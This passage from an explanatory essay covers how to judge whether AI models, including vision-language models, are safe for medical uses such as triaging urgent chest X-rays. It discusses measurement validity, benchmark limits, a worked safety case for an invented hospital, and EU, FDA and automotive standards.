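The models date from 2024 and the participants were not ill, so the gap may differ today. Newer models might ask better questions, but only a test with real users can show whether they get more out of an incomplete account. The Swedish radiologists, by contrast, were trained readers whose software worked from the complete mammogram. A hospital therefore can't assume that a result from specialists applies to patients, or the reverse, even if both use the same model.

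### Models that change faster than trials

The first women joined the Swedish trial in April 2021, and the results on interval cancers appeared in January 2026. Developers of general models release new versions every few months. A serious objection to requiring a trial like this for every version is that hospitals would always be using outdated models, and some patients would come to harm that a newer model could have prevented.

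One reply is to run a full trial once and test each update against criteria fixed in advance. Much of what a trial establishes is about workflow, such as who reads which images, and this can stay the same when the software changes. Wong and colleagues, for example, compared Epic's first and second models at equal sensitivity on the same patients, with the first still running silently after the hospitals had switched to the second.

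The criteria have to cover more than average performance. Suppose the old version misses 100 of 1,000 archived cancers and the new one misses 90. The new version may still miss 30 that the old one found, while finding 40 that it missed. If those 30 are all of one type, radiologists who have learned to rely on the software for that type will now overlook them. Small permitted losses can also add up. If each update is allowed to be up to two percentage points less sensitive than the one before, five updates could lower sensitivity by ten points. Each update should therefore be compared with the version that went through the trial, as well as with the version it replaces.

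A hospital can also release an update in stages. It can run the update silently, then let staff use it while someone double-checks its output, and extend it to all patients only if the error counts stay within the limits. *Beyond Time Saved* describes DECIDE-AI, published guidance for early clinical evaluation, as suited to products that change while in use. *AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials partly so that only promising models go on to randomised trials, which are expensive.

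These methods work best for small changes. An update that gives longer explanations, or sounds more certain, may change how people respond to it, and a comparison on stored images cannot detect that. Replacing specialised software with a general vision-language model would be a larger change still, and it is hard to see how the old trial's results could apply to the new arrangement.

### When the conditions do not match

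A result from a hospital with similar patients, scanners and definitions strongly supports premise 5. If a developer has tested a model only on descriptions of everyday scenes, the premise does not hold at all for cancer screening, because the equipment, the prevalence and the meaning of a correct answer are all different.

A model may do better or worse in a new place than it did in the original test. Epic had measured areas under the curve of 0.83 to 0.86 for its second sepsis model, which then did slightly worse than that at Michigan and better at MetroHealth. Because a mismatched test can overstate or understate the error rate, a hospital cannot correct the score by deducting a safety margin unless it knows how large the shift is. A margin wide enough for the Toronto kidney model, whose area fell from 0.90 to 0.50, would lower even a perfect score to 0.60 and disqualify the model.

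## Assembling the evidence before use

After a hospital has counted a model's misses, checked that it uses the images and run it silently, the hospital still has to decide whether this evidence justifies using the model. Specialists in educational and psychological testing have worked on a similar problem for decades, because schools and employers also base decisions on scores from tasks that differ from the ones they care about.

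### Valid for what?

Messick (1995) argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity is a property of the conclusions people draw from test scores and the actions they take because of them, rather than of the test itself. The same arithmetic exam score may support the claim that a pupil can add fractions, but it hardly supports the claim that the pupil would make a good accountant.

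Messick describes two ways such a conclusion can go wrong. A test may leave out part of the ability. Captions rarely mention what is absent from an image, so a captioning test barely covers the ability to rule out a weapon. Scores may also vary for reasons unrelated to the ability. A pupil who knows the history may fail because the question is hard to read, and one who doesn't may pass because the wording gives the answer away. The small language model that beat radiologists on a chest X-ray benchmark without seeing any X-rays is an extreme case of such a giveaway. Messick thought every test has both problems to some degree.

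Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) turned this view into a procedure. Someone writes out the whole argument from the score to the decision, including every assumption, and then checks how plausible each assumption is. The five premises of the transfer argument are a list of such assumptions. More ambitious claims need more support, and evidence for an interpretation of a score does not by itself justify a particular use of it. Even if a description score proved that a model understands images, a hospital would need separate evidence that letting the model flag X-rays does more good than harm. Rejecting the model for that use would not show that it describes photographs badly.

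Some critics find this idea of validity too broad to be practical. Shepard (2016) replies that Kane's procedure helps people decide which claims to examine first. The psychologist Denny Borsboom and his colleagues disagree more fundamentally, arguing that a test is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure and that how people use the scores is a separate matter. The hospital would need the same evidence under either definition, because a test could measure scene description perfectly without showing whether the model should sort X-rays.

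### From benchmark scores to claims

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to AI. One of its case studies is ImageNet, where the same accuracy can serve as evidence for increasingly broad claims.

| Claim | What ImageNet accuracy leaves open |
|---|---|
| A network design can learn to label photographs like these | Whether some of the labels are wrong |
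| It learns visual features that help with other tasks | Whether they help with images unlike everyday photographs |
| It understands images | Whether it can locate objects, reason about space and answer questions about a scene |

Under their framework, a developer can use a description score as evidence about urgent X-rays in two ways. The developer can show directly, across many models, that description scores predict how many urgent X-rays a model misses. None of the large correlation studies did this, and Ke and colleagues found almost no relation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on chest X-rays. The developer can also argue indirectly that the description test measures a general visual ability that reading X-rays depends on. This argument requires a tested account of how the abilities relate to one another and to test scores. Psychologists have proposed such accounts for human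 intelligence tests, but Salaudeen and colleagues say that AI evaluation usually lacks one.

They also recommend setting the acceptable risk in advance and requiring more evidence where more harm is possible. For example, a claim about reasoning in medical triage would need strict conditions and independent replication, while one about reasoning in a puzzle game could rest on much less evidence.

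Most benchmarks supply little of this evidence. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 31% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. Many researchers also chose test items partly because they were easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that pupils take without calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score doesn't predict how it will handle larger numbers. Tests built from everyday photographs may mislead in a similar way, since people tend to photograph what is easy to see.

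The marking rule can matter as much as the test items, so a safety score quoted without it loses most of its meaning. Khan and Hadfield-Menell had several automatic graders judge the same answers from 13 language models. For one set of prompts, the benchmark's own grader marked about 97% of the answers as unsafe, while a stricter definition of "unsafe" gave about 12%.

Some people who build AI safety benchmarks don't rely on published ones for their own safety decisions. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five benchmark developers for *Between Rigor and Reality*. Those in industry based these decisions on user logs, user feedback and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). One participant thought a good benchmark score mainly let a company say its product was okay. The study can't show how common this is, because it had only five participants, recruited partly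 through the researchers' own contacts.

The *International AI Safety Report* reaches a similar conclusion from much more evidence. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that a system's results in pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be. They say the tests often seem to overstate usefulness because they leave out much of the complexity of real tasks, and that current techniques can reduce failure rates, but not to the level many high-stakes settings require. That last judgement rests on evidence from before December 2025 and may already be too pessimistic for some uses. However, better models do not by themselves close the evaluation gap, because it comes from the difference between the test and the use.

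### A safety case for urgent chest X-rays

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of British offshore oil platforms have had to write them since the 1990s, after the fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The writer of a safety case starts with one top claim, divides it into sub-claims and gives evidence for each. If a sub-claim fails, the writer has to change the system or narrow the top claim.

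Northgate Hospital, an invented example, takes 40,000 chest X-rays of adults a year. About 2% of them, or 800, show something urgent, such as a collapsed lung or a feeding tube in the airway. Radiologists read the X-rays in order of arrival. The hospital wants to use a general vision-language model to check each new X-ray and move the urgent ones to the front of the queue. Its top claim is that reordering the queue with one particular version of the model is acceptably safe at Northgate, provided that a radiologist still reads every X-ray.

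With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the model would flag 720 urgent X-rays and 1,960 others a year, or about seven a day. If each takes three minutes to read, the flagged X-rays would take a radiologist 22 minutes a day. On an average day, an urgent X-ray the model misses would wait at most 22 minutes longer than it would without the model. Northgate might accept a miss rate of 10% if the delay is that short. If it left unflagged X-rays until the next morning, a miss could delay treatment by many hours, and 10% would be far too high.

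The table sets out the rest of the case. The last column gives the contribution of a good score for describing everyday images.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What a good description score adds |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use: the model changes only the order of reading | Written procedure, a silent run, observation of staff | Nothing |
| Tolerable misses: it misses under 10% of urgent X-rays and flags at most ten X-rays a day | Northgate's own X-rays, at the planned threshold | A reason to test this model before others |
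| Image use: its flags depend on the urgent finding | Image swaps and erased findings | Evidence that it uses photographs, but little about X-rays |
| Subgroups: no important group has a much higher miss rate | Misses counted by finding, machine and type of patient | Nothing |
| Referral: X-rays it cannot assess go to a person at once | Tests with blurred, rotated and missing images | Very little, since models can fluently describe a missing image |
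| Monitoring: staff will notice a decline and switch the model off | Monthly counts, a stopping rule, a practice shutdown | A quick check for gross faults after an update |

The hospital has to decide what "urgent" means before it can count misses. Wallach and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, treat evaluating generative AI as a social science measurement problem, in which people should debate a concept separately from how they measure it. Northgate's doctors might agree that urgent X-rays should come first but disagree about whether a small collapsed lung is urgent. They could write a list of urgent findings, have two radiologists label the same X-rays, and measure their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, proposes a minimum of 0.67 for exploratory work and 0.80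 for scores that decide whether a system goes into use. The radiologists could agree perfectly and still be wrong, because both could overlook the same thing. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes the same point about benchmarks, which can give a stable score while leaving out much of the ability they are meant to measure.

Suppose that Northgate then takes 600 urgent X-rays from its archive, about nine months' worth, and the model misses 42, or 7%. The 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 9%, which is within the overall limit of 10%. But 60 of the 600 show a collapsed lung in a patient without a chest drain, and the model misses nine of those, or 15%. The upper limit for this group is about 25%, so the subgroup claim fails. Northgate could have the model retrained, and would then have to test it again. It could also narrow the top claim to exclude suspected collapsed lungs and have doctors continue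 to phone a radiologist about them.

The sub-claim about intended use is harder to support than it sounds because it depends on how people behave. Only about one in 470 unflagged X-rays would be urgent, so radiologists might gradually start to skim them. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) use the term "calibration debt" for a growing mismatch between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance the evidence warrants. Severe failures may be too rare to correct this mismatch. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend having people justify high-stakes decisions in their own words, but that would take too long for 40,000 X-rays. A second radiologist could reread a sample of the unflagged ones, but 1,000 of them would contain only about two urgent findings. Measuring how long radiologists spend on each X-ray would give an earlier warning of skimming.

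Monitoring depends on the same careful reading, since a radiologist who skims an X-ray may not notice the model's miss. If radiologists do notice, Northgate can count misses among its roughly 67 urgent X-rays a month. If it switched the model off after 12 misses in a month, it would detect a rise in the miss rate to 20% within the first month about 70% of the time.

The top claim needs all six sub-claims to be true. If the hospital is 95% sure of each, it can be only

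$$0.95^6 \approx 74\%$$

sure that all of them hold, assuming that they are independent. If nothing is known about how they are related, the guaranteed minimum is 70%. In practice nobody can put an exact probability on a written procedure. The calculation still shows why an impressive result for one sub-claim, such as the miss rate, cannot make up for weak evidence elsewhere.

### Criticisms of safety cases

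People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The engineer Nancy Leveson has criticized safety cases for encouraging this confirmation bias and argues that analysts should look for ways a system could be unsafe. A vendor could fill Northgate's file with description scores, exam results and fluent sample reports, all of them true, without supporting most of the sub-claims in the table.

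In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol plane caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board, although it had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for some 30 years. Writing the safety case had become paperwork, and the people who wrote it had left more than 40% of the hazards open. Relying on the plane's general record somewhat resembles the transfer argument, though 30 years of flying the same type of aircraft is far better evidence than a score for describing photographs.

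Haddon-Cave nevertheless recommended keeping safety cases, but he wanted them to be short, easy to understand, and written by the people who run the system. He also proposed calling them "risk cases" so that writers would start from the risks. A hospital can reduce confirmation bias further by paying an outside reviewer to argue against the top claim. Neither remedy helps much if the reviewer depends on the vendor for future work, or if managers have already promised a starting date.

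Unknown hazards are harder to address, because a safety case covers only what someone thought of. Before their silent trial, the developers of the Toronto kidney model would probably not have listed the image file format as a hazard. A silent run can reveal hazards that nobody predicted, but only if they occur during the run. A fault that affects one X-ray in 10,000 would appear about four times a year at Northgate, and there is a 37% chance that it would never appear in a three-month run. Monitoring has to catch the hazards that the silent run misses, so some patients may be exposed to a fault before anyone finds it.

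These criticisms apply at least as strongly to deciding without a safety case. The hospital would still rely on assumptions about its staff, patients and equipment, but nobody would have written them down for a critic to challenge.

### What regulators and standards require

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life, but it sets no minimum figure. Developers must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. They must test the system against measures and thresholds they chose in advance to suit its intended purpose, using data that represent the people and setting it is meant for. A description score can't meet these requirements for an X-ray tool, though a developer could include it as background.

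An amendment called the Digital Omnibus has postponed the duties, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

Salaudeen and colleagues point out that Article 51 of the Act does refer to benchmarks as indicators for deciding whether a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. Results on unrelated tasks can therefore affect which duties a model's developer has, but they do not show that a product built on the model reads X-rays accurately.

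Since 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had a device category for software that moves urgent scans up a radiologist's queue. Developers must show that the software triages effectively, using enough cases to estimate its performance for each important patient group and image type. In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software in general. It recommends that developers use test data separate from the training data and representative of the intended patients, report results for subgroups, and plan how to monitor performance after release. Unlike the triage rules, FDA guidance is not binding, even when final. Under either the rules or the draft guidance, results from describing photographs could at most supplement a test on chest X-rays.

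Two voluntary standards for driving rely more on argument. UL 4600, which covers autonomous vehicles and other autonomous products, requires a safety case but prescribes no particular road test or pass mark. It lists hazards and common mistakes the developer must consider. The developer can in principle use results from another task, but has to argue that they are relevant, and an independent assessor can reject the argument. A high score for describing street photographs might support a claim that the model recognizes common objects, but not a claim about how soon the car detects a pedestrian at night.

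ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing is broken. A camera and its software can work as designed and still fail to recognize a person carrying a large sheet of cardboard. Under the standard, developers search for conditions that trigger such failures, reduce the danger in the ones they find, and gather evidence that few dangerous ones remain undiscovered. Mistakes in describing street photographs could help with that search, because each one suggests a scene to try on a test track. Accurate descriptions are much less useful for showing that few dangerous scenes remain, since the photographs include only scenes somebody happened to photograph.
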